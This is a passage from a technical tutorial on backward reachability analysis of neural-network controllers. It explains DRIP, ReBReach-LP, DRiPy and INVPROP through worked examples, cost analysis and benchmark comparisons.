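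Bounding the closed loop in the direction of a face can also tighten the relaxation. BReach-LP bounds each control separately and combines the bounds afterwards. Suppose a face of the target limits the difference between two controls that both equal ReLU(z), so the true difference is always zero. Separate bounds pair one control's lower line with the other's upper line, so they allow a difference as large as the gap between the lines. When CROWN bounds the difference directly, the neuron's two coefficients cancel and the bound is exactly zero. Everett and colleagues took the idea of relaxing the whole closed loop from earlier work on forward reachability.

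Treating each face separately does lose something, though. Take the double integrator, with position p, velocity v and a single control u:

p' = p + v + 0.5u, v' = v + u.

Subtracting half the second equation from the first removes the control and gives p' − 0.5v' = p + 0.5v. If the target is 4.5 ≤ p' ≤ 5 and −0.25 ≤ v' ≤ 0.25, then p + 0.5v must lie between 4.375 and 5.125 whatever the network does. BReach-LP's linear programs enforce this constraint because they require one control value to satisfy all the target's inequalities at once. Each of DRIP's half-spaces comes from a single face, so together they may not enforce it. Adding 4.375 ≤ p' − 0.5v' ≤ 5.125 to the description of the target fixes this. The target stays the same, but CROWN now bounds two more directions, and those bounds involve no network error.

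### Relaxing over a polytope

The double integrator also shows why a better-shaped estimate of the backprojection set calls for a better-shaped domain for the relaxation. The inequality 4.375 ≤ p + 0.5v ≤ 5.125 describes a strip, which is slanted because a distant state moving quickly and a nearby one moving slowly can both arrive at the same obstacle. Suppose velocities run from −2 to 2 and the controller has a neuron whose input is p + 0.5v − 4.75. This input ranges from −0.375 to 0.375 over the strip, but from −2.375 to 2.375 over the smallest box around it, because the box includes corners that are both distant and fast. At zero, the gap between the ReLU and the upper line of its relaxation is 0.19 for the strip and 1.19 for the box.

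Standard CROWN implementations work over boxes because the minimum of a linear function over a box has a simple formula. Everett and colleagues found another shape with a simple formula for this minimum and used it to represent any bounded polytope exactly.

Every point of a polytope is a weighted average of its corners:

x = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + s_kv_k,

where v₁, …, v_k are the corners, and the weights s₁, …, s_k are at least zero and add up to 1. The set of all such weight vectors is called a simplex. DRIP places an extra linear layer in front of the closed loop, with the corners as its weight matrix. The input to this enlarged network is now a list of weights instead of a state. As the weights run over the simplex, the output of the new layer runs over the polytope and nothing else.

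The minimum of a linear function over a simplex is its smallest coefficient, which here is the function's lowest value at any corner of the polytope. CROWN can therefore compute the range of each first-layer neuron over the polytope exactly, and these tighter ranges also improve the bounds in later layers. For the final bound on each target face, the substitution stops just before the added layer, so the result is an inequality on the states that DRIP can use as a new face.

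The drawback is that DRIP requires a list of corners, while its estimates are lists of inequalities. Converting the inequalities into corners, called vertex enumeration, can take a lot of computation. The DRIP-HPoly variant avoids this conversion by keeping the estimate as a polytope and using LPs to draw a box around it whenever a relaxation domain is needed. Everett and colleagues suggest this variant for systems with many state variables. To measure each idea separately, they also tested a version of BReach-LP whose only change is that it refines its boxes.

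| Method | Shape of the BP estimate | Relaxation domain after the first round |
|---|---|---|
| BReach-LP | Box | None (one round only) |
| BReach-LP with refinement | Box | The previous box |
| DRIP-HPoly | Polytope | A box around the previous polytope |
| DRIP | Polytope | The previous polytope |

All the refining methods give the same numbers in the running example, because in one dimension every bounded polytope is an interval.

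### Where refinement stalls

The one-dimensional example also makes DRIP look better than it would in higher dimensions. The table of rounds shows that the gap at the kink shrinks only from 0.417 to 0.335. The estimate still converges because only the gap at x = 1, the edge of the true set, matters. The upper line touches ReLU at both ends of the neuron's interval, which here is the domain itself, so the gap at 1 disappears as the end of the domain approaches 1.

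In two dimensions, the edge of the set usually runs through the middle of some neuron's interval. Take a system with state (x₁, x₂) in which x₁ never changes and

x₂' = x₂ − 0.5 ReLU(x₁).

The target is −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, and the control limits let the controller lower x₂ by at most 0.5. The top edge of the true BP set is flat at x₂ = 1 while x₁ is negative, then rises to 1.5 at x₁ = 1. DRIP's first round replaces this bent edge with a straight line from 1 to 1.5, which is at 1.25 when x₁ = 0. The state (0, 1.2) lies below this line, so DRIP can't rule it out, even though its x₂ stays at 1.2 and it misses the target. The next round changes nothing, because x₁ still runs from −1 to 1 and the lines bounding the neuron are the same, so the approximation ratio stays at 1.125 in every later round.

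DRIP's bound here is the convex hull of the true set, the smallest convex set that contains it. Each run of DRIP returns a convex polytope, so a single run cannot give a tighter bound. The error comes from a dent in the top edge of the true set, which any convex set containing it must fill in. Splitting the domain at x₁ = 0 would remove this error.

DRIP can also stop shrinking the estimate well before it reaches the convex hull, depending on the starting set. Akinwande and colleagues write that DRIP removes the need for prior bounds on the controller's output. The published algorithm starts from the BR set, which does depend on control limits. But the proof works from any set that contains P, so an analyst without control limits could start from the operating region. In the running example, starting from [−10, 10] gives successive estimates of [−1, 4], [−1, 1.5], [−1, 1.143] and [−1, 1.045].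 The upper limit again approaches 1, but the lower limit stays at −1, while the true lower limit is −0.5.

The cause is CROWN's choice of lower line. On all of these intervals it picks the line z, which is exact for positive inputs and too low for negative ones. With this line, the relaxed controller could push the state −1 up to −0.5, although the real controller does not move it. Every round therefore gives the same lower limit. The flat line, 0, would have given a lower limit of −0.5 at once. A simple fix is to run CROWN with both lines and keep both sets of half-spaces, which is sound because each relaxation is valid by itself. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) goes further with the INVPROP algorithm, which tunes the slopes of these lines by gradient ascent.

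So the nested estimates always converge to a limit that contains P, but that limit can depend on where they start and may be larger than P. Everett and colleagues left convergence properties to future work. When the volume stops shrinking, an analyst can infer that more rounds of the same kind probably won't help, but not how close the estimate is to P.

### Results on the double integrator

Everett and colleagues compared all four methods on the double integrator, using the controller from the earlier BReach-LP test. They computed estimates five time steps back and measured the error at the last step as the estimate's excess area divided by the area of the true BP set.

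Refinement alone made BReach-LP's boxes substantially tighter over five rounds, but further rounds brought no improvement. The sets in this system are slanted, so a box around them includes large empty corners that refinement can't cut off.

Polytope estimates made a large difference. With five rounds, DRIP-HPoly produced nearly perfect bounds for the first three time steps and somewhat loose bounds for the last two. It was also faster than refining boxes because direct formulas replace many of the linear programs. Full DRIP, which also uses the polytope as the relaxation domain, gave much tighter bounds for the last two steps in a similar running time. With only one round, DRIP and DRIP-HPoly gave the same results because both begin with the box around the BR set.

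DRIP's final-step error was 371 times lower than BReach-LP's, and both took about 0.3 seconds to run. Neither method divided its sets into cells.

That number is a ratio of errors, so it can become very large as the better method's estimate approaches the true set and its error approaches zero. If an error falls from 37.1 to 0.1, it has fallen by a factor of 371, but the estimate has shrunk from 38.1 times the true area to 1.1 times, a factor of about 35. The number also reflects the combined effect of refinement, polytope estimates and polytope domains, and the plateau with boxes suggests that refinement alone could not have produced it. It comes from one system with two state variables and ten hidden neurons, where listing corners is easy.

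### A certificate for the ground robot

The second test used the ground robot, which BReach-LP had shown to be safe for nine steps from one starting region. DRIP proved a much stronger result with a single backward step.

Everett and colleagues divided the obstacle into a 2×2 grid of cells, a quarter as many as in the earlier work. They ran DRIP on each cell for 15 rounds and took the convex hull of all the resulting corners. The one-step estimate began larger than the obstacle and shrank until it lay entirely inside the obstacle at 15 rounds.

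This settles the question for every horizon. If the one-step estimate lies inside the obstacle, a trajectory in the obstacle at step k must also have been there at step k − 1, and so on back to the start. A robot that begins outside the obstacle therefore never enters it. Rober and colleagues had already proved this containment rule and used it to stop after one step in their analysis of a simulated quadrotor with six state variables.

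Tightness matters more for this test than for most. If an estimate extends even slightly beyond the obstacle, the analyst can conclude nothing from it about later steps and has to continue backward with a target larger than the original. Everett and colleagues also simulated 400 trajectories from random starting points, but the certificate doesn't depend on them.

The certificate assumes linear dynamics with no disturbances. It covers the robot's position only at time steps, which are one second apart, so a path that clips a corner of the obstacle between two steps would not violate it.

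### The cost of keeping every face

DRIP's estimates are nested because it keeps all its inequalities, and the list gets long. Let n be the number of state variables, r the number of refinement rounds per time step, and N the number of time steps. The starting box has 2n faces. If the target is also a box, each round adds up to 2n more, so the first time step ends with at most 2n(1 + r). At the second time step, this estimate is the target, and each round adds one face for every face it has. After N steps, the count is at most

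2n(1 + r + r² + … + r^N),

which grows as the number of rounds to the power of the number of steps. For the double integrator with five rounds per step, the limit is 24 faces after one step, 124 after two and 15,624 after five.

Most of these faces are redundant. After four rounds of the running example, the list holds ten inequalities, and all but x ≥ −0.5 and x ≤ 1.003 could be deleted without changing the estimate. In higher dimensions, finding the redundant inequalities requires solving more linear programs.

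The number of corners can also be a problem for full DRIP. A polygon has only as many corners as sides, so this is not a great problem with two state variables. With n state variables, however, the maximum number of corners grows roughly as the number of faces raised to the power ⌊n/2⌋. A system with six state variables has up to 72 faces after one time step with five rounds, and a polytope of that size can have as many as 54,672 corners. Each corner becomes an input to the added layer, and CROWN's running time grows with the cube of layer width.

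Everett and colleagues derived worst-case running times for both variants. In DRIP-HPoly, the time spent on linear programs grows as r^(1.5N + 1) · n^2.5. In DRIP, the time spent on vertex enumeration alone grows as r^(N(2 + ⌊n/2⌋)) · n^(3 + ⌊n/2⌋), where ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down. DRIP's exponent on r is therefore 3N with two state variables and 5N with six. Both running times are exponential in the number of time steps, N, but only DRIP's exponent on r increases with the state dimension, n.

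These are upper limits, and an analysis can stay far below them. For example, the ground robot analysis needed one time step, so there was no growth from step to step.

For longer horizons, Everett and colleagues suggest solving LPs at each round or time step to replace the polytope with an outer bound that has a fixed number of faces, such as a box. A box around an estimate still contains P, so the result stays sound. If the analyst boxes only the finished estimate at each time step, the double integrator never has more than 24 faces at once. But boxing brings back the wrapping effect, which the polytopes avoided in the rotation example. Everett and colleagues found that they didn't need to replace the polytopes for their test systems, though none of those runs went back more than five steps.

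DRIP may work less well over ten time steps. Kotha and colleagues left it out of their ten-step evaluation of INVPROP on the double integrator because DRIP's implementation became numerically unstable. They report that INVPROP gave tighter bounds in preliminary experiments, but give no figures.

The DRIP paper doesn't explain the instability. The number of faces is a plausible cause, since its upper bound for ten steps with five rounds each is about 49 million. Successive rounds also produce faces that are almost parallel and very close together, like those at the limits 1.012 and 1.003 in the running example. Where two such faces meet, a tiny rounding error can move the corner a long way. If a corner moves inward, the polytope that DRIP relaxes over may no longer contain the whole BP set, and the proof of soundness no longer applies to the computed result.

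## Refining over several steps and with nonlinear plants

DRIP uses concrete analysis, which means it finishes each time step before starting the next and carries over only the resulting set. When the sets are boxes, the estimate over several steps can be poor even if the box at each step is the tightest possible. The whole first box becomes the target for the next step, so refinement can't remove states that lead only to the part of that box outside the true backprojection set.

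The system that rotates the plane by 45 degrees has no network error for refinement to reduce, but its boxes still double in area at every step.

Symbolic analysis keeps several steps in one optimization problem. For two steps, it looks for a state x and a middle state x₁ such that

x₁ = f(x) and f(x₁) ∈ T.

The intermediate state stays a variable, so it has to lead to the real target, and the analysis draws a box only around the final estimate. In the rotation example, this makes the estimate exact after both two and eight steps. The drawback is that each extra step adds another copy of the plant and the controller to the problem.

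### ReBReach-LP

For linear plants, the larger problem is still an LP. Rober and colleagues introduced this approach in 2022 as ReBReach-LP, which tightened BReach-LP's estimates on the double integrator by solving a further round of LPs.

1. **Run BReach-LP** over the whole horizon and store the box P̄_t for each step t.
2. **Relax the controller again**, this time over each P̄_t instead of the larger BR set.
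3. **Link the steps.** For each state variable at step t, find its smallest and largest value subject to the whole path to the target. Each state on the path must lie in its stored box, each control must lie between the bounds for its step, each state must follow from the one before, and the last must lie in the target.

Any real trajectory into the target satisfies all these constraints, so the new boxes still contain the true BP sets. The new boxes also lie inside the old ones.

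The method combines domain refinement (step 2) with symbolic analysis (step 3). In the running example, BReach-LP's two-step estimate ends at 2.522, while the true set ends at 2. Relaxing again over [−0.5, 1.214] limits the middle state to 1.048, and relaxing over [−0.5, 2.522] then limits the starting state to 2.157. All of this gain comes from the new relaxations, because a box can describe any one-dimensional interval exactly and linking the steps symbolically adds nothing. In the rotation example, all of the gain comes from linking the steps.

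A later variant, HyBReach-LP, gives some idea of how much of the gain comes from each change on a real controller. It links the steps during the first pass, but relaxes the newest step over the BR set. In their longer paper, Rober and colleagues reran the double integrator test and measured final errors of 24.5 for BReach-LP, 4.68 for HyBReach-LP and 2.97 for ReBReach-LP. Linking the steps, with tighter relaxations for the later ones, therefore removed most of the error, and relaxing the newest step again removed a little more. After they sped up the LP code and skipped LPs that couldn't change the answer, the three methods took 0.86, 0.84 and 1.43 seconds, so linking the steps added almost no computation time on this small problem.

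Some error remains because the linked steps use relaxed controllers. Rober and colleagues divided the domain into a 100 × 100 grid and still couldn't bring the error to zero. A path that the relaxation permits can pass through every box and end in the target, even though the real network would never produce it.

### Nonlinear plants

A car's change in position depends on its speed multiplied by the cosine of its heading. An LP can't contain that product, but a MILP can contain piecewise-linear bounds on it, with integer variables that select the piece. Once the problem has integer variables, it can also represent the ReLU network exactly. For a neuron with input z in the interval [l, h] that contains zero, a standard encoding of the output y uses one variable s that must be 0 or 1:

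y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ h·s, y ≤ z − l(1 − s).

These constraints force y to equal z when s is 1 and to equal zero when s is 0. Allowing s to take any value between 0 and 1 would produce the straight upper line that CROWN uses.

The size of the domain still matters, although the network no longer contributes any error. The bounds on the plant are looser over a larger domain. More neurons are also unstable there, so the solver has more combinations of zeros and ones to search. If the solver runs out of time, it can still return a proven bound, but that bound may be much looser than the exact answer.

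The longer paper by Rober and colleagues uses BReach-MILP to apply this to obstacles. The algorithm bounds the plant over the operating region, uses the control limits to compute a box around the BR set, and then bounds the plant again over that box. Finally, it adds the exact controller and solves for the BP box.

Rober and colleagues used it to certify a nonlinear version of the ground robot for nine steps. The BP sets moved steadily to the right, away from the obstacle, which was odd for a controller designed to avoid it. They traced this to a fault in the controller. They had represented the heading as an angle from 0 to 2π, so the correct output was near 0 just above the horizontal axis and near 2π just below it. A ReLU network is continuous, so its output must pass through π somewhere between the two, and a heading of π sends a robot on the right of the obstacle straight into it. If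 the headings had run from −π to π, the fault would have been on the left, where the robot in this test started, and the BP sets would have reached the starting region.

For another target, the team added a symbolic step after every third concrete one. The symbolic boxes were tighter than the concrete ones, though both loosened over time. They chose this compromise because a fully symbolic analysis of a nonlinear plant takes much more computation than the LPs for a linear plant.

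### DRiPy

BReach-MILP uses the control limits to shrink the domain once. Akinwande and colleagues instead refine it repeatedly, as in DRIP. Their algorithm, DRiPy, starts with the operating region D and handles one time step as follows.

1. **Encode the controller** as a MILP over D.
2. **Enclose the plant in polyhedra.** For each nonlinear function in the dynamics, place a grid of points over D and choose a lower and an upper value at each point. Divide the grid into simplices (intervals in one dimension, triangles in two) and join the values linearly over each. The result is a chain of polyhedra that contains the function's graph, and a MILP can represent it.
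3. **Solve for a box.** Find the smallest and largest value of each state variable such that the state lies in D and the next state lies in the target. The disturbance can take any permitted value. A system with n state variables needs 2n MILPs.
4. **Make this box the new D.**
5. **Repeat** until the old volume divided by the new volume, minus 1, falls below a threshold α, or until the algorithm reaches a maximum number of rounds.

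In their tests, Akinwande and colleagues set α to 0.01 and the maximum to ten rounds.

A nonlinear version of the running example shows the loop at work. Keep the controller u = −0.5 ReLU(x) and the target [−0.5, 0.5], but change the plant to

x' = x + 0.1x² + u,

with the operating region [−4, 4]. Inside this region, the true BP set is [−0.528, 0.854]. Suppose the analyst encloses x² with one polyhedron, using the straight line between the curve's endpoints as the upper bound and a parallel line that touches the curve from below as the lower bound. On a domain of width w, the gap between the lines is w²/4, so halving the domain makes the bounds four times tighter.

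| Round | Domain | Gap in the bounds on 0.1x² | New box | Old width / new width − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−4, 4] | 1.600 | [−2.100, 1.000] | 158% |
| 2 | [−2.100, 1.000] | 0.240 | [−0.798, 1.000] | 72% |
| 3 | [−0.798, 1.000] | 0.081 | [−0.568, 0.963] | 17% |
| 4 | [−0.568, 0.963] | 0.059 | [−0.534, 0.934] | 4.3% |
| 5 | [−0.534, 0.934] | 0.054 | [−0.529, 0.933] | 0.4% |

The loop stops after round 5 with an approximation ratio of 1.06. The lower limit is almost exact, but the upper limit would stay near 0.933 even with more rounds, because the lower line never touches the curve at the right-hand end of the domain. A finer grid would tighten the upper limit, since cutting the domain in half divides the gap between the line and the curve in each half by four.

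### An operating region instead of control limits

DRiPy doesn't need control limits because it never computes a BR set. It includes the controller in the problem from the first round, so the state determines the control. It does need a bounded operating region, because no straight line can lie above x² over the whole number line and the ReLU encoding needs finite values for l and h.

The result applies only inside that region. In the example, the state −10 moves to 0, in the middle of the target, but DRiPy never finds it because the search starts at −4. If the region were [−12, 12] instead, the estimate would have to cover two separate groups of dangerous states, one near −10 and one near 0. The smallest box around both is 11.3 wide, although the dangerous states fill only 2.4 of that width, and more rounds could not shrink it. The region therefore has to cover every state the system will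 visit, including those between the start and the target, but a needlessly large region can make the estimate much too large.

This condition is easy to break. Akinwande and colleagues require the initial set to lie inside the operating region, but in the printed figures for their Unicycle car, the region covers speeds from −1 to 1 while the initial speeds are 1.50 to 1.51. This may be a misprint. If the figures are correct, a box inside the region could never overlap the initial set, even if every initial state led to a collision.

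### Several steps in one MILP

The simplest way to go back several steps is to run DRiPy once per step, each time with the latest box as the target. This brings back the wrapping effect, so Akinwande and colleagues also give a symbolic version. Their two-step problem finds the smallest value of each variable of x subject to

x' = x + (y + u + ε)δ,
x'' = x' + (y' + u' + ε')δ,
x'' ∈ T, and x, x' ∈ D.

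Here δ is the length of a time step, ε and ε' are disturbances, and u and u' are the controller's outputs at x and x'. The polyhedral enclosures bound y and y', the rates of change due to the plant. Maximizing instead of minimizing gives the upper limits, and the refinement loop works as before.

This problem can become hard to solve over more steps because of the number of integer variables. The largest Unicycle controller has 1,000 hidden neurons, so a problem covering five steps needs up to 5,000 binary variables for the controller, plus those that select the pieces of the plant's enclosures.

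The paper therefore suggests running the concrete analysis first and then using the box from each step as the domain for the matching state in the symbolic problem. In the two-step problem, x' would have to lie in the one-step box and x in the two-step box. The smaller domains tighten the bounds on the plant and fix some of the on-off choices in advance. The symbolic problem then removes states that lead only to the corners of the earlier boxes. ReBReach-LP follows the same order for linear plants.

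### Results on three benchmarks

Akinwande and colleagues tested DRiPy on three systems, each with a small, a medium and a large controller:

- **TORA**, a cart with four state variables. Its controllers have three hidden layers of 50, 100 or 200 neurons.
- **Unicycle**, a simple car with four state variables. Its controllers have one hidden layer of 250, 500 or 1,000 neurons.
- **Attitude**, a model of an aircraft's orientation and rotation with six state variables. Its controllers have three hidden layers of 32, 64 or 128 neurons.

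The baseline was the nonlinear method of Rober and colleagues, which the FaBRIC paper calls HyBReach-MILP. All runs went back five steps with symbolic analysis and used the same processor. Each solver call had a 900-second limit. Each cell below gives the time in seconds, then the volume of the estimate.

| Benchmark | HyBReach-MILP | DRiPy without refinement | DRiPy with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
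| TORA, small | 1.14 s; 0.144 | 1.63 s; 0.167 | 5.17 s; 0.0416 |
| TORA, medium | 1.14 s; 0.139 | 2.63 s; 0.157 | 5.20 s; 0.0411 |
| TORA, large | 1.40 s; 0.144 | 2.53 s; 0.166 | 6.68 s; 0.0416 |
| Unicycle, small | 5,501 s; 1,840 | 61 s; 151 | 1,898 s; 40 |
| Unicycle, medium | 4,981 s; 1,700 | 55 s; 151 | 125 s; 42 |
| Unicycle, large | 4,740 s; 1,820 | 101 s; 151 | 1,611 s; 42 |
| Attitude, small | 1,872 s; 373,000 | 78 s; 25,700 | 1,166 s; 125 |
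| Attitude, medium | 1,903 s; 373,000 | 91 s; 25,700 | 1,060 s; 125 |
| Attitude, large | 2,257 s; 373,000 | 146 s; 25,700 | 627 s; 125 |

With refinement, DRiPy gave the smallest set in every case. It took less time than HyBReach-MILP on Unicycle and Attitude but about 4.5 times as long on TORA.

The benefit of refinement depends heavily on the system. On small Attitude, refinement cut the volume by a factor of 206 but increased the time by a factor of 15. On small Unicycle, it cut the volume by a factor of only 3.8 and increased the time by a factor of 31. Volume exaggerates the difference because modest cuts in each of Attitude's six dimensions multiply into a large one. Per state variable, the Attitude box became about 2.4 times narrower on average, and the Unicycle box about 1.4 times narrower.

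Running time is also hard to predict from the size of the network. Medium Unicycle took only 2.3 times as long with refinement as without, which Akinwande and colleagues attribute to fewer rounds, and large Attitude took less time than small Attitude. Ten rounds, each as long as the unrefined run, would not explain the 31-fold increase on small Unicycle. Either some rounds took longer or the loop ran separately at several time steps, but the paper gives no breakdown.

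### How far to trust the comparison

The baseline's volumes on the two harder systems are weak evidence of how precise its method could be with enough time, because HyBReach-MILP often reached the time limit and the table then uses the bounds the solver had proved by that point. On Attitude, the resulting box fills 63 percent of the operating region.

One can check the Unicycle estimates by hand. Each step lasts 0.2 seconds and the printed region limits the speed to 1, so five steps can change each position coordinate by at most 1. The obstacle extends 0.2 from the origin, so every state that leads to it lies within 1.2 of the origin in each coordinate. A box containing those positions, with every heading and permitted speed, has a volume of 72. HyBReach-MILP's estimate is about 25 times as large, and unrefined DRiPy's is twice as large. Only the refined estimate is smaller than the box.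 If the intended speed range was instead −2 to 2, the box's volume would be 487, still about a quarter of HyBReach-MILP's estimate.

Two further choices affect the HyBReach-MILP baseline. The method needs control limits, which Akinwande and colleagues found by a parameter search. If the limits are too wide, it starts with a large domain, so part of the measured gap may come from the search. On Attitude, HyBReach-MILP timed out unless they gave it a coarser approximation of the plant than DRiPy had.

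TORA is the fairest test of the two encodings, since every tool finished within seconds. HyBReach-MILP was faster than unrefined DRiPy and produced a slightly smaller set, which Akinwande and colleagues expected because HyBReach-MILP represents the plant more precisely. Refinement then gave DRiPy a set about 3.5 times smaller than HyBReach-MILP's. But the refinement loop would work with any sound method that returns a box, including HyBReach-MILP, and the paper doesn't test that combination. Comparing DRiPy's results with and without refinement is therefore a better way to measure the value of refinement.

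The table also doesn't include the true volumes, so it can't show how close the refined sets are to them. The refined Attitude estimate has about 290,000 times the volume of the set to avoid, which makes it roughly eight times as wide in an average dimension. Some of that growth may be real, since many states can lead to a small target in five steps.

The comparison omits at least one competing method for nonlinear plants. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems*, over-approximate BP sets with hybrid zonotopes, which combine continuous and binary variables and so can describe sets that aren't convex. A hybrid zonotope can cover two separate groups of dangerous states without including the gap between them, which a single box would have to include. Their method also allows general activation functions, while DRiPy assumes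 ReLU.

Larger controllers may need a different solver. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports that MILP encodings do not scale to large networks. Its algorithm, CLIPPER, still links all the time steps in one structure, but it computes bounds by propagation on graphics processors. Where the bounds are too loose, it divides the problem by splitting a neuron's on and off cases or by cutting the domain of a plant enclosure. CLIPPER works forward from the initial states, so it doesn't yet replace DRiPy for backward analysis.

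## Bounding the closed loop with INVPROP

DRIP and DRiPy use the target to shrink the set of states, then bound the hidden neurons again over the smaller set. In DRIP, the target therefore affects a neuron's bounds only through this set. INVPROP (Kotha et al., NeurIPS 2023) uses the target directly when bounding each neuron, and it needs no LP or MILP solver.

Given a network, an input domain X and linear constraints on the output, INVPROP finds a set that contains every input in X whose output satisfies the constraints. If the network represents the closed loop and the constraints describe an obstacle, these inputs make up the BP set.

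### From an exact problem to a fast bound

A convex estimate is an intersection of half-spaces, and each half-space needs a direction c and a limit. The best limit is the solution to

minimize c·x, subject to x ∈ X and Hf(x) + d ≤ 0,

where the matrix H and the vector d describe the target's faces. If the minimum is m, then every state in the BP set satisfies c·x ≥ m. Any number below m also gives a valid half-space, only a looser one, so a lower bound on the minimum is enough. Kotha and colleagues reach one in three steps.

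1. **MILP.** Encode each ReLU exactly. This gives the true minimum, but the problem is NP-complete, so solving it can take far too long.
2. **LP.** Replace each unstable ReLU y = ReLU(z) with three inequalities: y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, and y no higher than CROWN's upper line. This admits more combinations of values, so the minimum can only fall.
3. **Lagrangian dual.** Move the constraints into the objective, each with a multiplier that penalizes violations. A formula then gives a lower bound on the LP's minimum for any allowed choice of multipliers.

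An LP solver could solve one problem per direction. But INVPROP also tightens the lower and upper bounds of every hidden neuron, which would take two LPs per neuron in every round. Kotha and colleagues found that this required too much computation, so they use the dual.

### The multiplier on the target

The most important multiplier is γ, which applies to the target. Leaving the network as it is for now, the problem becomes

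minimize c·x + γ·(Hf(x) + d) over all x ∈ X, with γ ≥ 0.

For a state that reaches the target, everything in the bracket is zero or negative, so the added term cannot raise the objective. The new minimum is therefore never above the old one. This holds for every γ ≥ 0, so a poor choice of γ makes the bound loose, but the bound is still valid.

In the running example, the upper limit on x comes from minimizing −x, and only the face x' ≤ 0.5 matters. Over the domain [−0.5, 2.5], CROWN's upper line for the ReLU gives x' ≥ 0.583x − 0.208. The penalized objective is then at least

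−x + γ(0.583x − 0.708),

which is linear in x and so has its minimum at one end of the domain.

| γ | Where the minimum lies | Proven upper limit on x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | x = 2.5 | 1.75 |
| 1.714 | Both ends | 1.214 |
| 2 | x = −0.5 | 1.5 |

The best multiplier gives 1.214, the same limit that BReach-LP found with a linear program. With γ = 0, the target has no effect and the bound is the end of the domain. For a hidden neuron, γ = 0 leaves ordinary bound propagation with adjustable lower lines, a method called α-CROWN. INVPROP generalizes that method by adding γ.

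Each face of the target has its own multiplier, so INVPROP can combine faces that DRIP treats separately. In the double integrator example, DRIP could miss the constraint p + 0.5v ≤ 5.125 unless the analyst added a face to the target. INVPROP can derive it by giving p' ≤ 5 a multiplier of 1 and v' ≥ −0.25 a multiplier of 0.5, which cancels the control and all the error from relaxing the network.

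We can also use the multiplier to prove that no state in the domain reaches the target. Suppose X is the forward set [1.2, 1.5] from the earlier example, where the neuron is always active and x' = 0.5x. With γ = 5, the bound gives x ≤ 0.7. No state in X satisfies this, so the system cannot enter the target from X. An analyst who knows the starting states can therefore use the time-matched forward sets as INVPROP's input domains.

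### Computing the bound in one backward pass

The penalized objective is a weighted sum of the network's inputs and outputs. Kotha and colleagues point out that this sum is the output of a slightly larger network with a skip connection from the input to the end. Standard bound propagation can therefore compute a lower bound on it.

1. Start at the output with the coefficients γ·H.
2. Carry the coefficients back layer by layer with CROWN's substitution, but leave the slope α of each unstable neuron's lower line adjustable. Wherever the substitution uses an upper line, it adds a negative constant to the bound.
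3. At the input, add c. For each state variable with a positive coefficient, take the lower end of its range. Otherwise take the upper end.

The constant in step 2 is the neuron's coefficient times the gap between its upper line and the ReLU at zero. Wider neuron intervals increase this gap, which loosens the final bound. To bound a hidden neuron, INVPROP runs the same pass but adds a coefficient of 1 or −1 at that neuron instead of adding c at the input.

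Gradient ascent then adjusts α and γ to raise the bound, keeping α between 0 and 1 and γ at or above zero. Kotha and colleagues start every α at 0.5 and every γ at 0.025. With the best values, the bound equals the LP's minimum, and it is valid even if the ascent stops early.

Adjusting α also tightens the lower limit in the running example. Starting from [−10, 10], DRIP stalled at −1, whereas INVPROP reaches the correct limit of −0.5 with α = 0 and γ = 1.

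### Why every neuron has to be revisited

Ordinary bound propagation can compute a network's bounds in one pass from the first layer to the last, because each neuron's bounds depend only on earlier layers. In INVPROP, they also depend on later layers, which link the neuron to the target. The relaxations of these later layers depend on their own bounds, which in turn depend on the earlier layers. No single pass, in any order, can finalize all the bounds, so INVPROP repeats the following loop.

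1. Compute rough bounds for every neuron from the input domain alone.
2. Tighten the bounds of all neurons in the last hidden layer, then the layer before it, and so on back to the input.
3. Tighten the limits in the chosen directions c.
4. Return to step 2 unless these limits have stopped improving.

Each bound has its own α and γ. The neuron bounds don't depend on c, so the analyst can reuse them for every half-space.

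A small example from the paper shows how much tighter the bounds can be when the input domain and the later layers are used together. The input x lies in [−2, 2], the output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 1), and the target is an output between 1 and 1.02. The input domain alone limits the first neuron's input to [−2, 2], and the target and later layers alone imply only that it is at most 1.02. Together they limit it to [0, 0.01], because a negative x makes the output less than 1 and a positive x makes it 1 + 2x. The LP relaxation takes several rounds to approach this interval. The first round gives the correct upper limit but raises the lower limit only from −2 to −1.2, and the next three raise it to −0.014, −0.004 and −0.002.

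In this example and the running example, each neuron's input is the state itself or the state plus a constant, so tightening a neuron's bounds is the same as shrinking the domain. In the running example, INVPROP's rounds at their best settings give upper limits of 1.214, 1.048, 1.012 and 1.003, the same as DRIP's.

A network with more layers can behave differently. Suppose a network has two inputs, x and w, each between −1 and 1. The first hidden layer computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the next layer computes y = ReLU(0.7 − |x|). The outputs are y and w − y, and the target requires y ≤ 0.2 and w − y ≤ 0.

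The first requirement means that |x| ≥ 0.5. Those values lie at both ends of the range, so any convex domain that contains them must still run from −1 to 1, and domain refinement can't narrow the range of x. Over this range, the second-layer neuron's input runs from −0.3 to 0.7. The target requires y ≤ 0.2, and y is never below that input, so INVPROP can immediately lower that input's upper bound to 0.2.

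This also tightens the estimate of the states. At x = 0.8, the old neuron bounds allow w up to 0.14, while the new ones allow only up to 0.08. No convex estimate could give a lower limit there, although the true limit is 0.

Kotha and colleagues applied the same loop to a real controller in a ten-step test on the double integrator. Repeated tightening shrank the total width of the neuron intervals in the second hidden layer by two orders of magnitude and the volume of the final estimate by four orders of magnitude.

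### Turning the plant and controller into one network

Kotha and colleagues describe INVPROP for feedforward networks, in which each layer receives input only from the layer before. A closed loop doesn't have this form, because the next state, Ax + Bπ(x) + c, depends directly on the current state x as well as on the controller's output π(x). To represent the closed loop, a feedforward network has to carry x unchanged past the controller's hidden layers.

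Kotha and colleagues solve this by adding one neuron per state variable to each hidden layer. If M is a lower bound on the variable, then

x = ReLU(x − M) + M.

The neuron's input is never negative, so the ReLU is always active and passes the value on exactly. The last layer combines the state with the controller's output according to the plant's equation. For the running example on [−0.5, 2.5], the closed loop becomes

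x' = ReLU(x + 0.5) − 0.5 − 0.5 ReLU(x),

an ordinary network with two hidden neurons.

The more obvious formula, x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), needs no lower bound but gives worse results because both neurons are unstable whenever x can have either sign. On [−0.5, 2.5], relaxing them separately would allow the carried value to be anywhere from −0.417 to 0.417 when x = 0.

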